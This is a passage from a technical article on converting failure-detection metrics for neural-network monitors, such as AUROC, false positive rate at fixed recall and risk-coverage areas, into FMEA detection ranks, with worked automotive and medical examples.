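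Yatbaz and colleagues then trained versions of the monitor to predict whether the network would miss an object at a later moment. The AUROC was 0.692 for the current scan, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. The later scores may overstate how much advance warning the monitor gives, because persistent errors may contribute to them, as the authors note. If the network is missing a pedestrian now and still misses the same pedestrian 2.5 seconds later, a monitor that detects the present error will appear to have predicted the future one. For a rating, an alarm counts as early only if it comes early relative to the start of the hazard.

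Some monitors raise alarms that are correlated across frames by design. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses conditions such as weather, road type and time of day to estimate whether the network is likely to be wrong. These conditions hardly change over five frames, so the monitor gets little more than one chance to catch an error in that time. The paper evaluates the monitor in a suitable way, reusing the stopped-vehicle case to measure how far the monitor reduces hazardous situations and how far the vehicle can still carry out its mission.

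The safest method is to count hazards directly, without assumptions about independence. The team runs the monitor on continuous recordings, groups the bad frames that belong to one hazard, and counts the hazard as caught if at least one alarm came early enough. Suppose that a test contains 20 hazards of five frames each and the monitor raises an alarm on 70 of the 100 frames. Recall per frame is 70%, but the share of missed hazards depends on how the alarms are distributed. It is zero if every hazard has an alarm early enough, and 30% if the alarms cover 14 hazards completely and leave six without any.

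If the team has only isolated frames, it can use the miss rate per frame as a cautious substitute for the miss rate per hazard, provided that all hazards last equally long and an alarm on any frame would be early enough. Under those conditions, the share of missed hazards cannot exceed the share of missed frames. It can if hazards differ in length. For example, a monitor that catches every frame of one 90-frame hazard but misses ten one-frame hazards has a miss rate of 10% per frame and 91% per hazard. The pedestrian monitor's rank of 6 is based on the miss rate per frame, and the developers would need the original video sequences to find out whether it also holds per hazard.

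### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the hardware counterpart of recall. Köhler and Bertsche (2021), in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses*, write it as

DC = λ_dd / λ_d,

where λ_d is the rate of dangerous failures and λ_dd is the part of it that a safety mechanism detects or controls. One minus DC has the same form as a miss rate and converts to a rank in the same way.

Coverage is the average detection rate across failure modes, weighted by how often each mode occurs. Suppose a sensor fails in two ways. Its output freezes 90 times per billion hours of operation, and the diagnostics detect 99% of these failures. Its output drifts 10 times per billion hours, and the diagnostics detect 60% of those. Coverage is (90 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.60) / 100 = 95.1%, so 4.9% of failures escape, which gives a rank of 6. An unweighted average of 99% and 60% would put the escaping share at 20.5% and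 the rank at 10.

Recall is a weighted average too, but its weights come from the mix of failures in the test data. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of failures by day and 60% at night. If 95% of the failures in the test set happen by day, overall recall is 96.1% and the rank is 6. If only 70% of the failures in real driving happen by day, the same monitor's recall on the road is 86.6% and the rank is 8.

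One possible remedy, based on the hardware method, is to weight the miss rate for each condition by how common failures are in that condition on the road. Salay and colleagues use a similar weighted sum for their detector, and propose taking the frequency of rain from weather records and of car colours and shapes from sales statistics. Rare conditions can dominate the total. Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of their data but almost 90% of their estimate of how often the detector would miss a stopped vehicle for long enough to be dangerous.

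Like the monitoring rating, ISO 26262 also disregards safety measures that are slower than the fault-tolerant time interval, as Köhler and Bertsche explain. They extend the method to diagnostics that work only some of the time, such as a battery test that needs the strong current pulse from starting the engine. In their numerical example, the diagnostic covers 90% of faults when it works, and it can control faults in time during 60% of operation. As long as the overall probability of failure is small, the coverage is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The same multiplication applies to a monitor with 90% recall whose alarms are early enough 60% of the time.

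The failure model behind the numbers does not carry over to neural networks. Köhler and Bertsche restrict their analysis to random hardware faults with a constant failure rate, so a part that still works is equally likely to fail in any hour. A neural network's errors are systematic. It normally makes the same mistake on the same image, and how many mistakes it makes in an hour depends on where and when the car is driving. A failure rate can be a property of a resistor, but a neural network's failure rate measured on sunny roads in one city also depends on those conditions.

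Engineers also lack a full list of failure modes to weight. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) said that they could not produce failure models for machine learning. To do so, they would have to break the network into smaller components and analyse how each might fail, as a hardware engineer can for a circuit board. A team with a neural network instead has to define failure modes by their outcome, such as an overlooked pedestrian, and estimate from data how often they happen.

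The standards also treat the remaining failures differently for hardware and software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that ISO 26262 can accept a very low error rate in hardware, because nobody can eliminate random failures, but requires engineers to assess every software failure on the test set carefully, whatever the safety level. A hardware team with a coverage of 95.2% could carry the remaining 4.8% into its calculations as a residual failure rate. The developers of the pedestrian network would have to examine each failure, starting with the 48 that raised no alarm.

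## What do AUROC and false positive rate at a fixed recall say about the rating?

The pedestrian monitor gets its rank of 6 from a count of failures at one threshold. Researchers usually report AUROC instead, often with the false positive rate at 95% recall. An engineer who wants to install a published monitor can infer very little about its miss rate from AUROC, and the false positive rate at 95% recall is a false alarm rate in some papers and a miss rate in others.

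### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its false alarm rate at every threshold. Howard's tutorial in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) builds the curve by moving the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and calculating both rates at each step.

Suppose three failures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and five correct outputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold above 0.9 there are no alarms, so the ROC curve starts where recall and the false alarm rate are both zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 catches two of the three failures without a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.4 adds two false alarms and catches no more failures, so recall stays at 67% while the false alarm rate rises to 40%. At 0.3 the detector catches the last failure and recall reaches 100%. Lowering the threshold further only adds false alarms,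 until the detector flags everything.

AUROC is the area under this curve. Recall is two thirds over the first 40% of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.867. The same number is also a probability. There are 15 ways to pair a failure with a correct output, and the failure has the higher score in 13 of them, which again gives 0.867. In general,

AUROC = P(score of a random failure > score of a random correct output),

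with ties counting half. A detector that always ranks failures above correct outputs has an AUROC of 1, and one whose scores carry no information has an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated classifiers that make identical predictions. The first classifier's confidence is its true probability of being right, *p*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second is overconfident, and its confidence is 0.9 + 0.1*p*. Both have an AUROC of 0.82 because the order is the same. But an alarm that sounds when confidence is below 0.9 will flag about 90% of the first classifier's outputs and none of the second's, so the second would have a miss rate of 100% and a detection rank of 10.

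### Why AUROC does not determine a rank

A rank depends on one point of the ROC curve, and many different curves have the same area. The pedestrian monitor's recall of 95.2% at a false alarm rate of 6% is one such point, and it is consistent with any AUROC from 0.895 to 0.997.

In the other direction, AUROC does set an upper limit on the miss rate, but a weak one. If a detector misses a share *m* of failures at a false alarm rate *f*, it misses at least that share at every lower false alarm rate. The area above the curve, which is 1 − AUROC, must therefore be at least *m* × *f*, so

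miss rate ≤ (1 − AUROC) / false alarm rate.

With an AUROC of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 6%, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 83%, so every rank from 1 to 10 remains possible. To guarantee a rank of 6 or better at that false alarm rate, the AUROC must be at least 0.997.

Real curves are rarely so extreme, and one might hope that a plausible assumption about the scores would narrow the range. The usual assumption is that both groups of scores follow normal distributions. Let correct outputs have a mean score of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and let failures have a mean of *μ* and a spread of *σ*. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, the curve given in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* becomes

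recall = Φ((*μ* + Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)) / *σ*),

and the formula for the area in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* becomes

AUROC = Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *σ*²)).

Solving the first equation for the false alarm rate gives the cost of a chosen recall:

false alarm rate = Φ(*σ* × Φ⁻¹(recall) − *μ*).

An AUROC of 0.95 requires *μ* = 1.645 × √(1 + *σ*²). If *σ* is 0.5, then *μ* is 1.839 and the false alarm rate at 99% recall is Φ(0.5 × 2.326 − 1.839) = Φ(−0.676), or 25%. The table compares this detector with two others that have the same AUROC.

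| Spread of failure scores | False alarms at 95% recall | False alarms at 99% recall | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | Miss rate at 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 25% | 34.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 50% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 34.9% | 84% | 15.5% | 6.7% |

If the team accepts false alarms on 25% of correct outputs, the three detectors get ranks of 4, 6 and 7. The detector with the widest spread does worst because some of its failures have very low scores, and catching the last of them requires a threshold below the scores of most correct outputs. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the order reverses, and the detector with the widest spread misses the fewest failures. Their ROC curves cross, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* cites warnings that comparing AUROC is invalid in that case.

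That paper, which concerns the detection of disease in CT scans, also objects that AUROC averages recall over all false alarm rates, most of which never occur in clinical practice. Interpreting AUROC as the probability of ranking a pair correctly is no more useful to a doctor, since "patients do not attend outpatient clinics in pairs". The same is true of a car, where about half of a good detector's AUROC comes from false alarm rates above 50%, at which the car would treat most correct frames as failures. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives an extreme case from privacy research, where attacks that try to identify a model's training data can have high average accuracy yet identify nothing at realistic thresholds.

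Researchers can limit the average to a more relevant part of the curve. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, averages recall only over false alarm rates up to 40%, and counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. This is still an average, so it doesn't give a rank. But the paper's early recall at a single threshold would be more useful for a rating than ordinary recall, because it treats late alarms as misses. It would still overstate detection somewhat, because an alarm at the moment of failure leaves no time to respond.

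Jaeger and colleagues point out that a monitoring method which makes the classifier worse may also raise its own AUROC, because the added failures may be easy to detect. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 failures. If a change to the network adds 100 failures that all score higher than any correct output, the AUROC rises to 0.90, although the network now fails twice as often. The miss rate can improve in the same way, which is one reason an FMEA rates occurrence separately.

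### False positive rate at a fixed recall

Many papers also report the false positive rate at 95% recall, a single point on the curve often written FPR95 or FPR@95. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which looks for wrong steps in a language model's reasoning, treats errors as the positive class. Its FPR95 is the share of correct steps that the detector flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of errors.

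Under this definition every detector has a miss rate of 5%, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce that rate. Every detector therefore gets a rank of 6 on the radiotherapy limits of Huq and colleagues. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in systems trained by reinforcement learning, gives the range of possible scores as 0 for perfect separation to about 0.95 for an uninformative detector. A detector at either end gets a rank of 6. The metric shows how many false alarms come with that rank, which is useful to a team that has already decided it needs a 6.

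Yatbaz and colleagues report the false positive rate at several levels of recall. They count a frame as a failure if the network misses at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. The ranks in the table follow directly from the recall.

| Recall | Rank | False alarm rate | False alarm rate of random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 23.9% | 50% |
| 80% | 9 | 50.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 7 | 64.2% | 90% |
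| 95% | 6 | 75.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 4 | At least 91.9% | 99% |

This monitor could get a detection rating of 4, but it would raise a false alarm on more than 90% of the frames in which no road user was missed. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using it to supplement other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

One baseline in the same work uses the network's own confidence as the alarm score, and its AUROC of 0.436 is worse than chance. At its chosen threshold it still catches 98.4% of failures, but it does so by flagging 99% of the frames without a failure. Its miss rate of 1.6% gives it a rank of 5. A detection rating does not account for false alarms, so a worksheet that gives only the rank would make this baseline look better than most working monitors.

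### The opposite convention

Other papers treat correct outputs as the positive class. The "true positive rate" is then the share of correct outputs that the detector accepts, and the "false positive rate" is the share of failures that it accepts. A detector that accepts 95% of correct outputs raises false alarms on the other 5%, so the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. This miss rate converts directly to a rank.

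In the normal-score example, the detector with equal spreads has a false positive rate of 24.8% under both conventions. If failures are positive, it misses 5% of failures, raises false alarms on 24.8% of correct outputs and gets a 6. If correct outputs are positive, it misses 24.8% of failures, raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs and gets a 10. The false positive rates match only because the spreads are equal. For a spread of 0.5, the rate is 15.5% with failures positive and 34.9% with correct outputs positive. For a spread of 2, it is 34.9% with failures positive and 15.5% with correct outputs positive. Which of these last two detectors has the lower false positive rate therefore depends on the convention.

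In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found both conventions in research on unfamiliar inputs, among papers that cite one another without explaining the difference. They added a subscript to FPR95 to show which class is positive, but later papers still use the label without one. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) defines FPR95 as the probability that a detector accepts a misclassified example as correct, which makes it a miss rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts.

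| Source | Positive class | What the false positive rate at 95% measures | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Frames with a missed road user | False alarms | 6 by definition |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | Wrong reasoning steps | False alarms | 6 by definition |
| *OOD-RL-Bench* | Anomalies | False alarms | 6 by definition, for anomalies only |
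| *Probing Network Decisions* | Correct outputs | Missed failures | Follows from the value |
| *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* | Familiar inputs | Missed unfamiliar inputs | Follows from the value, for unfamiliar inputs only |

The two entries limited to anomalies or unfamiliar inputs cannot stand in for ranks for network failures.

Some papers don't say which class is positive. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), for example, reports a false positive rate of 67.5% at 95% recall for a standard confidence score on a set of small images. If failures are positive, the score gets a detection rating of 6 but raises many false alarms. If correct outputs are positive, it misses about two thirds of failures and gets a 10. The AUROC of 0.841 in the same row of results doesn't show which reading is right, because swapping the classes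 and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged. An engineer would have to check the evaluation code or ask the researchers.

### Converting published results

A few recent papers publish enough data to calculate a miss rate. The ranks below are based only on the chance of an alarm, so late alarms or failed responses could make them worse.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports results that need almost no conversion. Its monitor, FAME, detected 29 of 31 silent failures, a miss rate of 6.5%, which gives a rank of 7. It raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios of normal driving, and the paper calculates from this that the true false alarm rate is at most 3.6%, with 95% confidence. The rank is based on only two misses, so it is much less certain than the calculation makes it look.

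Miss rates and false alarm rates can also be calculated from counts of accepted errors. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested alarm scores on a classifier that got 708 of 10,000 small images wrong. The simplest score, one minus the classifier's highest class probability, had an AUROC of 0.923. If the system accepts the 9,000 images with the lowest alarm scores, it accepts 283 of the 708 errors, a miss rate of 40%. The other 1,000 images contain 425 errors and 575 correct predictions, so the false alarm rate is 575 out of 9,292 correct predictions, or 6.2%. The same calculation works for the other shares of accepted images that Gogulapati reports.

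| Images accepted | Errors accepted | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Rank | Miss rate estimated from AUROC | Rank from estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 46.3% | 1.1% | 5 | 2.7% | 6 |
| 70% | 43 | 25.1% | 6.1% | 7 | 8.9% | 7 |
| 80% | 98 | 15.0% | 13.8% | 8 | 16.4% | 9 |
| 90% | 283 | 6.2% | 40.0% | 10 | 31.7% | 10 |

A single AUROC thus covers ranks from 5 to 10. The last two columns test whether an engineer could guess the rank from only the AUROC and the false alarm rate, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spreads. The guess is right in two cases and one rank too high in the other two. This is better than one might expect, but such a guess is not evidence for a rating in an FMEA worksheet. The estimate is too pessimistic at high false alarm rates and too optimistic at 6.2%, the rate closest to what might be tolerable in a car.

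A better AUROC does not always mean a better rank either. When Gogulapati combined the classifier's confidence with a measure of how unusual each image was, the AUROC fell to 0.881. When the system accepts half the images, the combined score misses 34 errors and gets a rank of 6, compared with 8 errors and a rank of 5 for confidence alone. When the system accepts 90%, the combined score misses 286 errors, compared with 283 for confidence alone, and both get a 10.

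In the work of Yatbaz and colleagues, a version of the monitor that uses four scans and one that uses a single scan both raise an alarm when the estimated probability of a failure reaches 0.5. Both get a detection rating of 10 but, at that threshold, the four-scan version misses more failures (33.9% compared with 26.5%) despite its slightly higher AUROC. It also raises fewer false alarms (37.0% compared with 47.3%), so the two versions operate at different points on their curves.

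The threshold also makes the miss rate less stable than AUROC. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the four-scan version three times from different random starting points. The standard deviation across these runs was 0.003 for AUROC but 0.104 for recall at the 0.5 threshold. Two copies of a monitor can therefore have almost the same AUROC and quite different miss rates, so a team should measure the miss rate of the copy it will install.

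Earlier benchmark scores are mostly useful as history because they don't show how a current monitor would perform on a current network. In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues found little agreement on which metric to use, and chose AUROC and the false positive rate at 80% recall. They describe the task as predicting from a confidence score whether an output is correct. This suggests that correct outputs are the positives, so the false positive rate is the share of failures missed when 20% of correct outputs trigger false alarms. In 2023 tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, the ODIN detector missed 50.9% of house-number photographs and had an AUROC of 0.899 on them, but that score measures how well ODIN detects unfamiliar inputs, not failures.

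To support a rank, a paper should publish, for each failure mode, how many failures the test contained and how many raised an alarm at one stated threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask researchers to set that threshold without using the test data and to report the false alarm rate there too, which the team needs even though it doesn't affect the rank. Recall at a fixed false alarm rate, which *Reasoning's Razor* recommends where false alarms are a serious problem, works just as well, since the miss rate is one minus the recall. Publishing the whole ROC curve for each failure mode as numbers would be better still, because a team could then look up the miss rate at whatever false alarm rate is acceptable for its vehicle.

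## What does a risk-coverage curve add, and how is it converted?

Someone who relies on a monitored network may want to know how often its output is wrong when no alarm sounds. A risk-coverage curve shows this error rate at every threshold. Any point on the curve converts to a miss rate, and then to a detection rank, if the network's overall error rate is known.

### From the curve to a miss rate

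To draw a risk-coverage curve, researchers sort the test outputs from most to least confident and accept a growing share of them. Coverage is the share accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted outputs. When the eight outputs from the ROC example are sorted by rising alarm score, the fourth, seventh and eighth are failures.

| Outputs accepted | Coverage | Failures accepted | Selective risk | Miss rate |
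|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 6 | 75% | 1 | 16.7% | 33% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 2 | 28.6% | 67% |
| 8 | 100% | 3 | 37.5% | 100% |

At full coverage, selective risk equals the network's overall error rate. When the number of accepted outputs rises from four to six, selective risk falls by a third because the two additional outputs are correct, even though the detector still misses the same failure.

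Lower coverage usually means lower selective risk, but not always. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) plot risk-coverage curves for classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One classifier reached an error rate of 2% when it accepted 61.9% of the images. Another's error rate never fell below 5%, and at low coverage it rose as the classifier accepted fewer images. After Cattelan and Silva changed only how they calculated confidence from the second classifier's outputs, it reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage.

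The conversion takes one step. Selective risk times coverage is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. Dividing by the share of all outputs that are wrong gives

miss rate = selective risk × coverage / overall error rate.

In the invented example, the monitor accepts 17,908 of 20,000 frames, a coverage of 89.5%. Of these, 48 are wrong, a selective risk of 0.27%. The network's error rate is 5%, so the miss rate is 0.0027 × 0.895 / 0.05 = 4.8%, as before. The same three numbers give the false alarm rate:

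false alarm rate = 1 − coverage × (1 − selective risk) / accuracy,

which is again 6%.

Suppose another monitor for the same network accepts 90% of frames and cuts the error rate from 5% overall to 1% among accepted frames. Its miss rate is still 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 18%, or 180 of the 1,000 failures, which gives a rank of 9. Its false alarm rate is 6.2%, almost the same as the first monitor's, but it misses nearly four times as many failures.

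Coverage also limits what any monitor can achieve. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking this limit before comparing confidence scores. If a network is right on a share *p* of cases and the system accepts a share *c*, the accuracy among accepted outputs cannot exceed *p*/*c*, because rejecting some outputs does not make more of the others correct. At 98% coverage, a pedestrian monitor could flag only 400 frames, so even a perfect one would miss 600 of the 1,000 failures. A rank of 6 requires alarms on at least 4.75% of frames, even with no false alarms.

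Real monitors fall short of this ideal. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the shortfall to ambiguous inputs, limits of the classifier, confidence scores that misrank outputs, small samples and changes in the data. Recalibrating the scores to give accurate probabilities rarely helps, because it seldom changes the ranking.

### Why selective risk is not a detection rating

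Selective risk is a percentage of failures without an alarm, so it is tempting to look it up directly in the table of detection ranks. Rearranging the conversion shows the mistake:

selective risk = overall error rate × miss rate / coverage.

The occurrence rating (O) already ranks the overall error rate, so a team that enters selective risk as the detection rating (D) counts the network's accuracy twice.

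For example, the pedestrian network without a monitor accepts every frame, so its selective risk is 5%, which would give a D of 6. But none of its failures raises an alarm, so the correct rank is 10. With the monitor, the selective risk of 0.27% would give a 3 instead of the correct 6. If the developers then halved the network's error rate and the monitor kept its recall and false alarm rate, selective risk would fall to 0.13% and the mistaken rank would improve to 2, even though the monitor would be no better at detecting failures. O would already reflect the network's lower error rate.

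A statistical guarantee on selective risk does not ensure a low miss rate. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted images below a target. With a target of 5%, one confidence score accepted 8,482 of 10,000 test images, and only 2.05% of those were wrong. Yet these 174 errors were 24.6% of the classifier's 708 errors, and that miss rate gives a rank of 10. At this coverage, the 5% target would have allowed a miss rate of about 60%. Aiming for a rank of 6 would require a target of about 0.4%. A target of 10% would require no monitor, since the classifier was wrong on only 7.1% of all the images.

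The error can also make a rating too pessimistic. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a program that helps diagnose rare diseases, on patients with extremely rare conditions. Its first suggestion was right in 13.3% of cases. When it answered only the 10% of cases with the clearest lead over the second suggestion, it was right in 29.0%. Selective risk was therefore 71%, but the miss rate was 0.71 × 0.10 / 0.867 = 8.2%, which is a rank of 7. The rank is good mainly because the system passed 90% of cases to a person. Choosing the same number of cases at random would have given a miss rate of 10%, which is also a rank of 7.

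| System | Network's error rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Miss rate | Correct rank | Rank if selective risk is entered as D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian network, no monitor | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 10 | 6 |
| Pedestrian network with monitor | 5% | 89.5% | 0.27% | 4.8% | 6 | 3 |
| Better network, same recall and false alarm rate | 2.5% | 91.8% | 0.13% | 4.8% | 6 | 2 |
| Invented monitor that cuts errors to 1% | 5% | 90% | 1% | 18% | 9 | 4 |
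| Gogulapati, 5% target | 7.1% | 84.8% | 2.05% | 24.6% | 10 | 6 |
| Exomiser (Jiang and colleagues) | 86.7% | 10% | 71% | 8.2% | 7 | 10 |

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) defines generalized risk as the proportion of all images that a system both accepts and misclassifies, so there is no division by coverage. For the pedestrian monitor, it is 48 / 20,000 = 0.24%. This is the probability of an undetected failure, which is the product of the quantities that O and D rank, so it does not belong in the D column either. Dividing it by the error rate gives the miss rate.

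### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it reflects both how often the network fails and how well the monitor ranks the failures.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) show why researchers want a metric that does both. They took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 images and turned its 300 least confident correct predictions into errors. This made the system worse, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, the effect that Jaeger and colleagues warn of. The miss rate would also have looked better, falling by 39% at any threshold that flags all 300 altered predictions. AURC, where lower is better, rose from 0.0044 to 0.0061.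 It ranks the two systems correctly because it includes the failure rate, which is also why it cannot serve as D.

An AURC is hard to interpret without the network's error rate. If confidence scores carry no information, selective risk is the same at every coverage and AURC equals the error rate. If the scores are perfect, selective risk stays at zero until the system has accepted every correct output, and with an error rate *e* the area is approximately

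AURC of a perfect score = *e* + (1 − *e*) × ln(1 − *e*).

An AURC of 0.05 can therefore come from a useless monitor on a network that is wrong 5% of the time or a perfect monitor on one that is wrong 30% of the time.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) subtracts a perfect confidence score's area from AURC and calls the remainder excess AURC. For the simplest confidence score in Gogulapati's test, AURC is 0.0086, of which 0.0026 is unavoidable and 0.0060 is excess. Excess AURC still depends on the network's accuracy. A random score has an excess AURC of 0.049 on a network with a 5% error rate and 0.095 on one with a 10% error rate, although it is equally useless on both. Normalised versions, such as the one in *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), rescale the area between the values for a random and a perfect ranking.

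Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC itself. The group includes Jaeger and two colleagues who had recommended AURC with him. Their main criticism is that a few high-confidence failures dominate the area. At low coverage the system has accepted few outputs, so one failure makes up a large share of them. If the most confident of 10,000 outputs is a failure, it adds 1 to selective risk at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. Averaged over all 10,000 steps, it contributes 0.00098 to AURC. In Gogulapati's test, which had 708 failures, one such failure would account for 11% of the total AURC.

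Traub and colleagues found a case in which this changed the result. They compared two classifiers of small images, each with its own confidence score. One was more accurate and ranked failures better, but the other had the better AURC. Four of the more accurate system's 446 errors, all made with high confidence, caused the first four peaks in its curve. The images behind such confident failures were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test data.

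Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), the average generalized risk over all coverage levels. It has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

The formula follows from drawing two outputs at random and using the first one's confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second output is a failure and has higher confidence than the first. If the first output is correct and the second is a failure, the failure has higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC, which gives the first term. If both are failures, the second has higher confidence half the time, which gives the second term. For the same score in Gogulapati's test, the formula gives 0.0051 + 0.0025 = 0.0076, and the second term, 0.0025, would remain even with a perfect monitor.

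Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

### Why no area determines a rank

AURC and AUGRC weight each failure by its place in the confidence ranking. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weight in AURC is −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of outputs with lower confidence. In AUGRC, the weight is *G*. A detection rating, however, depends only on whether the failure raises an alarm at the chosen threshold.

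| Outputs with lower confidence than the failure | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC | At 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.00 | Missed |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | Missed |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | Missed |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | Caught |

At 90% coverage, the failure in the middle of the confidence ranking goes undetected just like the one at the top, but AURC gives the top one ten times the weight. One could defend this because no practical threshold would catch the most confident failures. AUGRC gives the top failure only twice the weight of the middle one, which is closer to the equal weight they get in a miss rate.

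AUGRC also adds nothing to AUROC once the accuracy is known. Jiang and colleagues point out that AUGRC always puts two scores on the same network in the same order as AUROC does. On a network with 95% accuracy, the three detectors with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95 all have an AUGRC of 0.0036, yet their detection ranks at a false alarm rate of 25% are 4, 6 and 7.

Comparing areas settles which monitor is better only if one curve is better everywhere. Ding and colleagues prove that, for networks of equal accuracy, one risk-coverage curve is better everywhere exactly when the corresponding ROC curve is. When curves cross, the better monitor depends on the coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a method that had the better area and did better at 50% to 70% coverage, but did worse at 80%. Jiang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they matched disease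 names to database entries. One score had the better AUGRC, but the other was 8.2 percentage points more accurate at 10% coverage, a difference that could be due to chance.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is more informative when it is restricted to relevant coverages, provided that researchers report the range. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a result about one signal, whether a language model's uncertainty falls steadily as it reasons. The original work had not stated the range of its AURC. For one combination of model and test, the signal beat all the simple alternatives when the area was calculated up to 73.7% coverage, but not over the full curve.

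*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to systems with two thresholds and to test sets that also contain unfamiliar inputs. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and the metric uses the pair with the lowest risk for each coverage level. It is therefore an optimistic bound for a car, which has to run with one pair that its developers fixed in advance.

*Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) measures the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) only where coverage is between the network's accuracy and 100%. Two ImageNet classifiers, ViT and SwinTran, had excess AURCs of 0.025 and 0.041 over the full curve, but almost identical partial areas of 0.0065. Nearly all of the difference came from thresholds that would flag more than about a sixth of the images.

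Ao and colleagues also report the accuracy at the point where this range begins, which they call the Trust Index. Unlike the areas, it refers to a single threshold, so it can be converted. SwinTran classifies 84.4% of all images correctly and has a Trust Index of 0.901, so its selective risk at 84.4% coverage is 9.9%. The miss rate is 0.099 × 0.844 / 0.156 = 54%, which gives a rank of 10.

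## How should the alarm threshold be chosen, and what do false alarms cost?

The pedestrian monitor raises an alarm on 6% of the frames that the network gets right. A camera that records ten frames per second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If driving resembles the test data, the network gets 34,200 of them right, and the monitor raises about 2,050 false alarms an hour. If every alarm triggered the brakes, the car would brake needlessly about once every 1.8 seconds. False alarms don't affect the monitor's rank of 6, which is based on the miss rate, so a team has to weigh them separately when it chooses the threshold.

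### How often alarms are false

Only 45.5% of the monitor's alarms are real, and that share shrinks as failures become rarer. With the same recall and false alarm rate, 13.8% of alarms would be real for a network that is wrong on 1% of frames, and 1.6% for one that is wrong on 0.1%, or 63 false alarms for every real one. For half of the second network's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 6% to just under 0.1%.

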